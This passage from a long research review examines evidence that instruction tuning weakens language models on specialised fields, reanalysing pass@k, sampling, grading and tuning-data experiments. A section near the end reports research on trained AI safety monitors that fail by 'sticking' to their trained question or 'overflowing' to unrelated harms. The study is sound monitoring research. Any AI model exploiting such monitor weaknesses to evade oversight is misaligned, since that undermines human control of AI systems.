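| Model | GSM8K gap, eight examples | MedCalc gap, one example | Gap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +2.57 | +4.97 | +2.40 |
| SmolLM-3B | −3.18 | −1.05 | +2.13 |
| Llama3-3B | +7.35 | −11.85 | −19.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.11 | −4.59 | −7.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.21 | −2.86 | −4.07 |
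| Llama3-70B | −3.86 | −19.10 | −15.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.29 | −4.20 | −2.91 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.05 | −14.61 | −12.56 |

With examples, every gap difference except Llama3-3B's changes sign, and six of the eight are negative. For the larger models, a reader would reject the claim based on the zero-shot scores but accept it based on the scores with examples.

Even the wording of a zero-shot prompt greatly affected scores. On the same medical questions, adding a request to think step by step raised tuned Kimi-K2's MedCalc score from 38.0 to 70.1 per cent and tuned Llama3-70B's from 21.8 to 44.9 per cent.

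### What twenty attempts measure

The scores with worked examples look more plausible, so their negative gap differences deserve attention. They support the claim only if pass@20 is fair to both tuned and base models.

If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

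A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, describes pass@1 as a measure of reliability, since it is how often a user who sees one answer will see a right one. Pass@k for larger $k$ measures coverage, or whether the model can produce a right answer at all.

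Coverage can favour an inconsistent model. Two models could each be right half the time on a single attempt, one because it has an even chance on every question and the other because it always gets the same half right and the rest wrong. With 20 attempts per question, the first scores almost 100 per cent and the second still scores 50. Later training often moves a model towards the second pattern. According to Rath and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers beat their base versions when the number of attempts, $k$, was small, but fell behind once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds.

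Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts one answer from each of the 20 most likely first tokens and continues each answer with the most likely token at every step.

For tuned models they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In effect, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results. At 0.05 the power is 20, so a token that was twice as likely as its rival becomes about a million times as likely. Most of a tuned model's 20 attempts would have been nearly identical, so its pass@20 was probably close to its pass@1, while the base model really did get 20 tries.

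Equal sampling might not have removed the whole advantage, because a tuned model's repeated answers can be less varied than its base version's. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, a model also used in the MedCalc comparison, on 200 questions about common misconceptions. Each version answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and Liu grouped answers with similar wording. The base version's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned version's into 3.58.

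That is an extreme case. Tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families averaged 7.27 and 7.87 groups in the same test. Liu also followed two series of models through successive stages of training. In the series built on Mistral-7B, the average fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after instruction tuning in the strict sense, then to 8.01 after preference training. In the other series, Tulu 3, the fully trained model averaged almost as many groups as its base, 9.31 against 9.46.

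Answer length matters too. When Liu raised the usual 40-token limit to 200, tuned Qwen3-14B averaged 8.30 groups on a subset of 50 questions, so a comparison by wording might find little difference between long calculations. In a test of 790 questions, Liu also found 322 for which an aligned model's answers fell into several groups by wording but only one by meaning.

Varied attempts help only if one of them is correct. Rath and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning model with one trained on its own shortest correct solutions. The reinforcement-learning model became less varied and the other became more varied, but their GSM8K scores were almost the same when each had 32 attempts per problem (pass@32 of 0.969 and 0.972). The reinforcement-learning model was clearly better only with a single attempt (pass@1 of 0.634 against 0.571).

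On some questions, however, varied guesses are very likely to include the right answer. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison because a model can raise its score by guessing repeatedly among a few options. Parts of MedCalc have a similar weakness. Risk and severity scores are often sums of points, so the answer is a small whole number, and 20 different guesses may cover most of the possible values. The same number of guesses is much less likely to include the correct laboratory value or dosage.

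The results by category suggest that this happened. Without worked examples, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3 per cent on the diagnosis questions, compared with 68.3 per cent for tuned Kimi-K2. The same tiny model scored 10.0 per cent on dosages and 5.0 per cent on dates. Guessing explains that pattern better than skill at diagnosis does.

We can estimate how much this matters. The published percentages imply that the test had 1,047 questions, 380 of them in the risk, severity and diagnosis categories. Separating these from the other 667 gives the following gaps for the two models with the most-quoted results:

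| Model and prompt | Gap on risk, severity and diagnosis | Gap on all other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, zero-shot | −16.3 | −0.3 |
| Kimi-K2, one example | −30.5 | −5.5 |
| Llama3-70B, zero-shot | −15.0 | −2.1 |
| Llama3-70B, one example | −37.1 | −8.8 |

Most of the base models' advantage comes from the questions that are easiest to guess. Without those questions, the gap difference with worked examples shrinks from −12.6 to −3.5 for Kimi-K2, and from −15.2 to −5.0 for Llama3-70B. Chance could explain either of the smaller differences, according to a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent. Even these may overstate the base models' advantage, because on the remaining questions the base models still had 20 different tries and the tuned models had closer to one.

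### Formats, graders and repeated rows

The tuned models also had to return their reasoning and their answer as two fields of JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. The base models could answer in any format, and a small helper model then extracted the first final answer. Anything a base model wrote after a correct answer therefore did not lower its score.

The helper was a reasonable choice for base models, and the researchers used software to repair the tuned models' broken JSON. But two models that perform similarly in free text may still perform differently when they must follow a format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3 and 88.7 per cent on hard mathematics when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to use a fixed format. A fairer test would let both the base and tuned models write freely and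 use the same helper for both.

On MATH-500, where answers contain mathematical notation, the gap between tuned and base models depended on which program scored the answers. Tuned Qwen3-14B was 10.8 points behind its base under the standard grader, but 0.8 points behind under a second program, Math-Verify. Qwen3-8B's deficit fell from 12.4 points to zero. Munjal and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that one program didn't recognise 1/4 when it was written with a slightly different fraction command, and that both rejected the answer "C" because the key had the letter in brackets. MedCalc and GSM8K answers are mostly plain numbers, so this problem is probably smaller there.

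The researchers also tested four tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, which changes MATH-500 problems so that a memorised method no longer works. Kimi-K2's score fell from 94.2 to 76.3 per cent. They take such drops as a sign that instruction-tuned models generalise poorly, but they give no base-model scores on the changed problems, so readers cannot tell whether tuning made the drop larger, smaller or neither.

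Some of the MedCalc results need explaining before anyone relies on them. Without worked examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have the same scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, even though different companies developed the models and they score very differently on GSM8K. In the seventh category, physical measurements, they score 85.42 and 86.25 per cent. Llama3-3B's overall base score of 62.1 is also higher than the 51.7 of the far larger Llama3-70B, but Llama3-3B's score drops to 46.4 when the prompt includes an example.

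The rows for the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B with one example and Qwen3-8B with none also match in every category. A copying error seems the most likely explanation for both matches, although the tables alone can't prove it. The gap difference of −38.3 for Llama3-3B, the most negative of all, depends on one of the matching rows.

Under the heading "No causal claims about instruction tuning", Munjal and colleagues explain that their comparison does not isolate which part of tuning is responsible, such as the data or the preference training. They also leave trying the same sampling method on tuned models to future work. They wanted to see whether tuned models keep their usual lead when base models get stronger sampling, so it made sense to give only the base models that sampling. The tuned models often lost their lead, but this comparison can't also show whether tuning does special damage in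 medicine.

### Clinical trials, finance, law, chemistry and code

No published comparison in any of these fields seems to provide all four scores on matched tasks, but several provide part of what is needed to calculate the gap difference.

In a SemEval contest on clinical trials, models had to decide whether a statement followed from a trial report. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) gives zero-shot results for a base Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct 0.2. The base model had an F1 of 0.65 and the tuned model 0.72. The contest also measured faithfulness, or how often a model changes its answer when it should. The base model scored 0.18 on this measure and the tuned model 0.68.

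The faithfulness scores are more revealing. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that always answered "true" would have an F1 of 0.67, so the base model's 0.65 may show very little understanding. Wysocka and colleagues found a similar difference between the base and tuned versions of Gemma on syllogisms about genes. In both cases, the tuned model responded more strongly to the content of a specialised text. Neither test had a counterpart on everyday subjects, where the improvement might have been even larger.

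*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. It compares base and tuned models on 94 tasks. In every model family, the tuned model did as well as its base or better. However, all the scores were poor, so tuning had little room to lower them.

For finance, medicine and law, the nearest results concern models tuned on the field itself. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) gives scores for Qwen3-1.7B before and after ordinary supervised training on one specialised task at a time. The general score is an average over three tests of broad knowledge and common sense:

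| Field | Change in specialised score | Change in general score | Gap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | +27.3 | −7.4 | +34.7 |
| Medicine | +12.6 | −6.4 | +19.0 |
| Law | +12.6 | −5.8 | +18.4 |

These gap differences are large and positive because the model gained in the specialised field and lost elsewhere. They show that tuning does not always damage specialised performance, but they don't test the claim about general chat tuning, which might include no finance or law. The starting model had probably already been chat-tuned, since Alibaba uses the name Qwen3-1.7B for its chat model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for the base version.

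Chemists can write the same molecule in several notations. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) tested chemistry models on several of these and compared them with the models they were trained from. With input in SMILES, a common notation that writes a molecule as a line of letters and symbols, ChemDFM-R-14B scored 0.72 for accuracy at finding the right molecule, while the general model it came from scored 0.27. But ChemDFM was worse than the general model at reading some other notations, so whether specialised training appears to have improved its chemistry depends on which notations are tested. Another chemistry model, Ether0-24B, did worse than its starting model on nearly every task.

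In programming, too, the result depends on the form of the task. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of two families of coding models. The tuned models tended to do better when the task came with written guidance. The base models were better at infilling, where the model has to fill a gap using the code before and after it. The tuned models sometimes added unnecessary code around the missing part.

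The researchers also tuned a base model themselves and tested it at intermediate stages to see how this develops. Its ability to follow instructions improved while its infilling generally declined. Both tasks are about code, so a domain effect can't explain why tuning improved one and damaged the other. If someone compared tuned and base models on infilling code and on answering questions about cookery, the gap difference would probably be negative, but it wouldn't be evidence of how well tuned models understand programming.

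On ordinary grammar, too, whether base or tuned models do better can depend on the task. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a calculation.

### Missed instructions on familiar subjects

The original claim concerns both accuracy and whether models ignore the task. Tuned models often fail to follow simple instructions elsewhere, so a compliance rate of 14 per cent on gene syllogisms is not strong evidence of a problem with genomics.

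*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) added a small task to multiple-choice questions from five existing tests. For example, a model might have to print the right answer in capitals, spell it backwards or, if it was a number, add one to it. Scores fell by an average of 36 per cent for GPT-4o and 90 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, compared with when the models only had to give the label of the right option. These falls are relative to the original score, so GPT-4o dropped from 0.81 to about 0.52.

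Some of that drop comes from mistakes rather than ignored instructions, since a model can try to spell a phrase backwards and get it wrong. But performance also fell when the extra instruction should have had no effect, such as an instruction to reformat a numerical answer when the answer was not a number. The models are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

Lim and Lim used an even simpler instruction in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2026). They gave 20 tuned models questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. The labels were letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. On average, the models gave a permitted label 99 per cent of the time with numbers, 51 per cent with letters and 44 per cent with Roman numerals.

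Many of the violations were ordinary numbers where the prompt required a letter or a Roman numeral. When the researchers accepted these too, the number of models with at least 80 per cent acceptable replies rose from 7 to 13. The two Phi-3 models almost never gave a permitted letter, though they usually or nearly always complied when the labels were numbers. Three worked examples raised the averages for letters and Roman numerals to 58 and 56 per cent, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

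All these models were open and fairly old, most were small enough to run on a personal computer, and the researchers compressed them to save memory. Stronger models can also fail after small changes. *FireBench* (2026) includes a test in which the model must put its answer inside a standard typesetting command for drawing a box. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct did this every time. When the test kept the same subject matter but replaced the command's curly brackets with square ones, GPT-4.1 complied 53 per cent of the time and Qwen3 73 per cent.

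None of these figures shows that tuning causes the failures, because most of the tests had no base models. The tests that did include them had mixed results. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that 29.0 per cent of the lists about familiar subjects from the tuned Gemma 4 31B had too few items, compared with 3.6 per cent of those from its base version. The base version made other mistakes more often, such as leaving out the list or mixing two layouts. Overall, the tuned model produced a higher share of lists with no format errors, 53.9 per cent against 43.6 per cent.

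Lim and Lim compared five of their tuned models with the base versions. Tuning raised average accuracy in all five pairs without worked examples and in four of the five with them. A reply counted as correct only if it used the right label, so accuracy also reflects how well the models followed the required label style. Some gains were large, such as 30 points for Qwen2.5-14B with Roman numerals. But tuning narrowed the differences between label styles in only half of the ten comparisons.

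These results are averages over all of MMLU-Pro, which includes law and chemistry as well as history and psychology. Breaking down the same replies by subject would show whether models use forbidden labels more often on the more specialised questions. Doing the same for the base versions would show whether this gap in compliance differs between tuned and base models.

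## Testing tuning data as the cause

If a tuned model fell further behind its base version on genomics than on cookery, the cause could be the tuning data, preference training, safety training or the chat template. To test whether the tuning data is a cause, researchers need to change it and keep the rest of the training the same. Several teams have done this, but mostly with puzzles and general knowledge, and rarely with expert subjects.

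### How a sentence pattern can stand in for its meaning

Instruction tuning rewards a model for predicting the right response, whatever clue the model uses to get there. For example, every question of the form "Where is Paris located?" in a tuning set might have a country as its answer. A model could learn to read the question, or it could learn the shortcut of naming the matching country whenever a sentence has this form. Both methods give the right answer to every training item, so training doesn't favour reading the question over the shortcut. The difference appears only later, when someone uses the same sentence pattern for another purpose or asks for a country in a different way.

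Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call these patterns syntactic templates. A template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A template $t$ is a misleading clue to a domain $d$ when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t)$$

To find out whether a model relies on the template, the researchers write each prompt in five ways:

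| Variant | Example | Compared with the training wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Identical |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same pattern and meaning, new words |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same pattern, altered meaning |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same pattern, no meaning |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | New pattern, same meaning |

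In the researchers' example, the model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This is weak evidence on its own, because Paris and France occur together so often in ordinary text that the model may need only the word "Paris" to answer. The researchers therefore put each pair of names into a template from another domain as well. The model should do equally well with both templates if it has memorised the pair, but worse with the one from the other domain if it relies on the template.

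### An experiment with the pattern built in

Shaib and colleagues created 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book. They used 17 kinds of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind its own template. For countries, the template put the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" between the place and the country. They kept the wording vague so that no single word would reveal the subject.

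They then trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on these examples, starting from both the base and the tuned version of each. These are the scores for the largest, with 13 billion parameters:

| Variant | Tuned start, usual template | Tuned start, other template | Base start, usual template | Base start, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
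| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The large fall from 0.94 to 0.40 came from a fairly small amount of training, but the base version fell just as far. On the exact wording, the chat-tuned models lost 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54, from smallest to largest, and the base models lost 0.56, 0.45 and 0.57. The new training data caused the drop in both cases, and earlier chat tuning neither created the habit nor did much to prevent it.

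The experiment shows that a model can learn such a habit, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers tied each kind of fact to one template. Real tuning data links wording to task less strictly. FLAN, for example, has ten phrasings for each dataset, so the wording still partly predicts the task, but a model benefits more from using the instruction's content.

Part of the drop also comes from the vague wording, since the template was often the only clue to which fact the researchers wanted. In one test item, the model had to complete a sentence saying that the United Kingdom has a fundamental association with something. The right answer was London, but the model wrote "England". In another, it had to name what corresponds to Catalonia, and it wrote "province" instead of "Spain". A careful human reader could easily give the same answers, since neither sentence indicates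 that the answer should be a capital or a country.

The high scores on antonyms are also weaker evidence than they look. The antonym version of the country template says that a place "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. To lack a detachment is to be attached, so the sentence means roughly what it did before. The tuned model scored only 0.13 on disfluent prompts, which keep the training pattern exactly, so it must have depended on the words as well as their parts of speech.

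### The same test on released models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this tendency in models that others had trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a later collection of FLAN-style data. One of these, Sentiment140, involves classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompts used synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with templates that counted as in-domain and 0.36 with the others. GPT-4o-mini fell from 1.00 to 0.44 and OLMo-2-7B from 0.85 to 0.48, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 both times. On E-SNLI, which involves determining whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

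The way the researchers sorted the templates produces some of these drops. They could not see which templates a model had seen with which tweets, so they inferred this from its answers. If the model answered correctly when a tweet was presented in a template's exact wording, they counted that template as in-domain for the tweet, and if it answered wrongly, they counted it as cross-domain. They then tested reworded versions of both. A model that has failed a prompt will probably do badly on a close copy of it, whatever the reason for the failure.

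A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of wordings correctly for half of the pairings of a tweet and a template, and 30 per cent for the other half, for reasons unrelated to sentence patterns. If we sort the pairings by whether the model got one wording right and then try a second wording, the model will score about 66 per cent on the pairings it got right and 41 per cent on those it got wrong. That is a drop of 25 points without any reliance on syntax, compared with GPT-4o's drop of 33 points.

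The samples also seem to have been tiny. GPT-4o's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of 1/16, rounded to two decimal places, and its four cross-domain scores are all multiples of 1/14, rounded the same way. If its 0.69 is 11 out of 16 and its 0.36 is 5 out of 14, the margin of error on the difference is about ±34 points, as large as the difference.

Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on it. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

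This research also uses "domain" in an unusual sense. In the first experiment, a domain is a kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace, and in the second it is a dataset. Neither is an expert field. If the mechanism operates in expert fields, failures should depend on the sentence pattern, not the subject. If Llama-3's tuning data mostly presented premises and conclusions as puzzles, the mechanism could explain its puzzle-style replies to the gene syllogisms, but then syllogisms about dogs should produce the same replies.

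A test that varies both the pattern and the subject could separate the two. *CausalFlip* (2026) takes a step in this direction, using questions about cause and effect written so that the topic would point to the wrong answer. Models could still exploit the phrasing, so the paper uses two forms of the questions, one a direct question and the other a statement to confirm or deny.

### What happens when the training prompts vary

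A cleaner test of the tuning data uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,981 positions from small one-box puzzles, each with the correct next move. The training instructions always called the moves up, down, left and right, but the test instructions renamed them, for instance as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

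A Qwen2.5-7B model solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. The researchers then set up a fake version, in which the instructions asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. The model solved 93 per cent of these, so it had kept its skill at the puzzle but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. The low score on the renamed puzzles alone would have looked like an inability to plan. Early in training, most of the model's answers had used the new names when the prompt asked for them, but this share fell quickly.

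Next, the researchers gave the moves random names in every training example and explained the names in the prompt. The model now solved 92 per cent of puzzles with letters as moves, 89 per cent with numbers and 84 per cent with a mixture of symbols, up from zero in each case. Its success in the fake version dropped to zero, as it should. A Llama model gave nearly the same results. Little else in the training had changed, so the fixed wording must have caused most of the failure.

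Varied names did not make the models better at Sokoban itself. Qwen's success rate on larger grids with two boxes fell from 19 to 9 per cent. The study covers only two tasks and two models, and the other task, an arithmetic card game, is no more specialised than Sokoban.

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) separates format from subject more directly. It tested a small Qwen model on software tools and scenarios that were missing from its training data. In simple one-step tasks, performance after supervised tuning held up when only the content was new, but dropped sharply when the format was new as well. If expert subjects behave like new tools, an unfamiliar answer format should hurt performance more than an unfamiliar field.

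### How much variety is enough

An earlier experiment tried to measure how many different instructions a model must be trained on before it can follow new ones. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to follow rules for replacing letters. Given the rule that "iss" becomes "art", for example, the model should turn "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every training set had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than about 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples they had of each, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded.

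The exact thresholds probably mean little for a modern chat model, but the same experiment also found that when all the training rules had one restricted shape, such as letters that always repeat several times, models often failed on rules with less repetition. Mixing several restricted shapes helped if there were enough rules. By analogy, thousands of instructions about a single kind of task might not prepare a model for other kinds. With 10,000 or more rules, though, models performed well even when a few rules supplied most of the examples, so a field could be rare in the tuning data without being a problem.

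Zhang and colleagues also tuned Mistral-7B, a base model, on real instructions. After tuning on 40,000 items of mathematics, code and logic, the model averaged 24.0 on a test of following precise instructions. Replacing half of those items with general instructions raised the score to 46.3. The average on the other tests, which included mathematics, coding and general knowledge, changed little, from 50.3 to 51.0. Compared with the mixed data, the narrow data therefore mainly hurt the model's ability to follow instructions.

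Including some general instructions in a specialist model's tuning data can help, but adding more can reduce the benefit. A coding model tuned on 20,000 coding examples scored 64.2 on average. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5.

In *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that real tuning sets had few examples from some areas with plenty of pretraining text, notably code and scientific literature. They identified these areas by representing texts as points on a map, then had a larger model rewrite texts from them as instructions with answers. After the new examples were added to the tuning data of three models, average scores across eight tests rose by 3.8, 1.1 and 0.9 points.

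If a lack of science instructions had kept these models from using their scientific knowledge, adding such instructions should have helped most on science. Scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose by 7.1, 7.1 and 4.6 points, which seems to fit that prediction. But the models had started at 17.7, 12.1 and 20.2 per cent, and even after the gains none scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. As with the gene syllogisms, answers in the wrong form could explain scores that low, so the new data may have improved the form of the answers rather than the science.

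### When narrow training overrides a new prompt

Anthropic researchers have found a similar failure in models that other developers might use to monitor AI systems. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to read a conversation and give a one-word verdict on whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. When they then asked a trained model whether the user in similar conversations was French, it still answered yes for the harmful conversations. It had answered this question correctly before the training.

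The researchers call this failure "sticking". They also found "overflowing", in which the model applies the old question too broadly. A model trained to spot cyberattacks also flagged requests about chemical weapons or misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In both cases, the model seemed to have learned its task from the training examples and stopped relying on the prompt.

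This pattern is nearly the reverse of the original complaint about tuned models. A model can ignore its instructions because the material is too familiar, and follow them again when the domain changes. Sticking happened when the conversations closely resembled the training data. Martin and Roger did not see it on records of AI agents at work, because these looked different enough. On those records, with a new question, training on cyberattacks gave 75 per cent of the improvement that training on the agent records would have given.

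Rewording the question did no harm, nor did asking for yes or no instead of 1 or 0. Lin and colleagues saw a different result in Sokoban, perhaps because every Qwen3 model here had already learned to handle many ways of asking for a yes-or-no answer.

Training on general instruction data largely fixed both problems. After this training, a model that had been tuned on the classification task mostly answered the question in the prompt again and lost only a little classification accuracy. Commercial chat models are trained on a lot of this data, so they should be less prone to sticking to one task than a model tuned for a single narrow purpose.

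### Habits that survive general chat tuning

Models could still pick up habits from general chat tuning itself. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits by comparing the base and tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In a typical task, the prompt gives one person's answers to several survey questions and asks the model to predict the next answer. To do well, the model has to rely on this person's answers rather than on what people usually say.

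Tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly improved it in 7. But on tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2. Tuned models could therefore still use examples to apply what they had learned in training, but were worse at using them to override it. The comparison is fair to the tuned models because the researchers tried both plain and chat-style prompts and kept the best result.

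Tuning often changes a model's confidence more than its answers. On one set of survey questions, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent after tuning, but its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability fell from about 22 per cent to under 2 because the tuned model was far too confident in nearly the same guesses.

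Most of the tasks concern opinions and preferences, but one comes from chemistry, which allows a rough check on whether loss rises more on specialised material. Gemma's loss rose by 54 per cent on the chemistry data, 49 per cent on data about public opinion around the world, and 69 per cent on users' chat messages. For Qwen, the increases were 39, 45 and 43 per cent. Chemistry doesn't stand out for either model, although losses on such different tasks are hard to compare.

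Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong priors that a few examples cannot shift, or that too much of the tuning data has one correct answer. To test whether other data could avoid the problem, they trained the same base models on tasks with many valid answers. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, these models were as accurate as the base versions in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. Further training on inputs and outputs doesn't have to make a model inflexible, so the more likely cause is the content of the usual tuning data or the preference training that follows it.

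*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests that conflict with typical tuning data. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without a list or separate paragraphs. Another gives ten easy questions and asks the model to get exactly five right. The test has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, covering 23 subjects from law to biology.

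The best model in English, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7 per cent. Qwen's reasoning versions scored much higher than its other versions, with 54.2 against 40.3 per cent for the larger pair. However, the larger reasoning version did worse on questions with no right option, such as one that asks how many televisions a factory makes in 20 days and offers only wrong totals. It handled 5.9 per cent of these well in English, compared with 34.8 per cent for the other version in that pair.

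*Inverse IFEval* attributes the models' failures to tuning data, whose writers nearly always produce tidy, correct answers. That is plausible, but the paper tests no base models, and deliberate mistakes may also be rare in pretraining text. The reasoning models were also tuned, so their higher scores show that a tuned model can break the habit of giving such answers. As with Lim and Lim's test, scores for each subject would be more useful here than overall scores.

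### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Another possible cause is that supervised tuning trains models to copy written responses. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good attempts, might then avoid the problem. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that this difference matters a great deal.

Researchers trained a Llama model to navigate city streets from written directions, using compass points such as north and southwest as its possible moves, then tested it with left and right instead. The model initially chose the correct move 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent after supervised tuning on compass points and 91.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. In a card game where the jack, queen and king changed value for the test, supervised tuning lowered the success rate from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent, while reinforcement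 learning raised it from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent. The reinforcement learning followed some supervised tuning, which the researchers found necessary to give the model's answers a stable form.

The compass experiment has the same weakness as Sokoban with fixed names, because every training prompt described the moves in the same way. Lin and colleagues showed that varied prompts remove much of the problem. When they also gave the model written reasoning to copy, Qwen solved 97 to 100 per cent of the puzzles with renamed moves, compared with 55 to 76 per cent for their version trained by reinforcement learning. That version may not have been a strong baseline, because the equivalent Llama model solved only 43 per cent of even the original puzzles.

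The amount of data may explain more of the difference. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that reinforcement learning usually gets eight attempts at each problem, while supervised tuning gets one answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised tuning with one answer per problem did less well. Given as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, supervised tuning did as well, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better. Larger training sets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and the researchers think these are what carried over to new tasks.

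Some of the failures in this study were probably due to the form of the models' answers. After supervised tuning on answers from a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0 per cent on MATH-500 but only 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, well below the score of around 10 per cent expected from guessing among up to ten options. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

These results are only a partial defence of supervised tuning. The reasoning that Lin and colleagues' models copied came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, as did 90 per cent of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. The results show that a model can learn flexible behaviour by copying examples, if they are good and varied enough, but not that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Reinforcement learning may still be better at avoiding shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning for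 Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that, on new combinations of familiar elements, reinforcement learning avoids supervised tuning's tendency to copy frequent patterns from the training data.

The length of training and the quality of the data can also change the result. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. The Qwen3-14B base model scored 64.2 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. After 640 training steps and one pass through about 20,000 worked solutions, it scored 59.8. With the same number of steps but larger batches and eight passes, it scored 68.9. A researcher who stopped after one pass could have concluded that supervised tuning damages instruction following.

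After eight passes, Ren and colleagues' models had these scores on hard science questions (GPQA) and on instruction following (IFEval). The last column is for NuminaMath, a set of mathematics solutions of lower quality:

| Model and test | Base | Checked long solutions | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 44.1 | 63.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 39.7 | 48.5 | 37.2 |
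| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 54.8 | 56.6 | 37.8 |
| InternLM2.5-20B, GPQA | 20.9 | 41.4 | 29.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B, IFEval | 51.1 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

These comparisons are with base models, on a specialised subject that the tuning data left out. All three models improved at graduate-level science when tuned on good solutions. After tuning on poor ones, both Qwen models got worse at science and all three models got much worse at following instructions. All the prompts were zero-shot, so some of the gains may come from answering in the right format, especially for InternLM, whose base version scored below chance on GPQA. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised tuning generally stops a model from handling a field missing from its tuning data.

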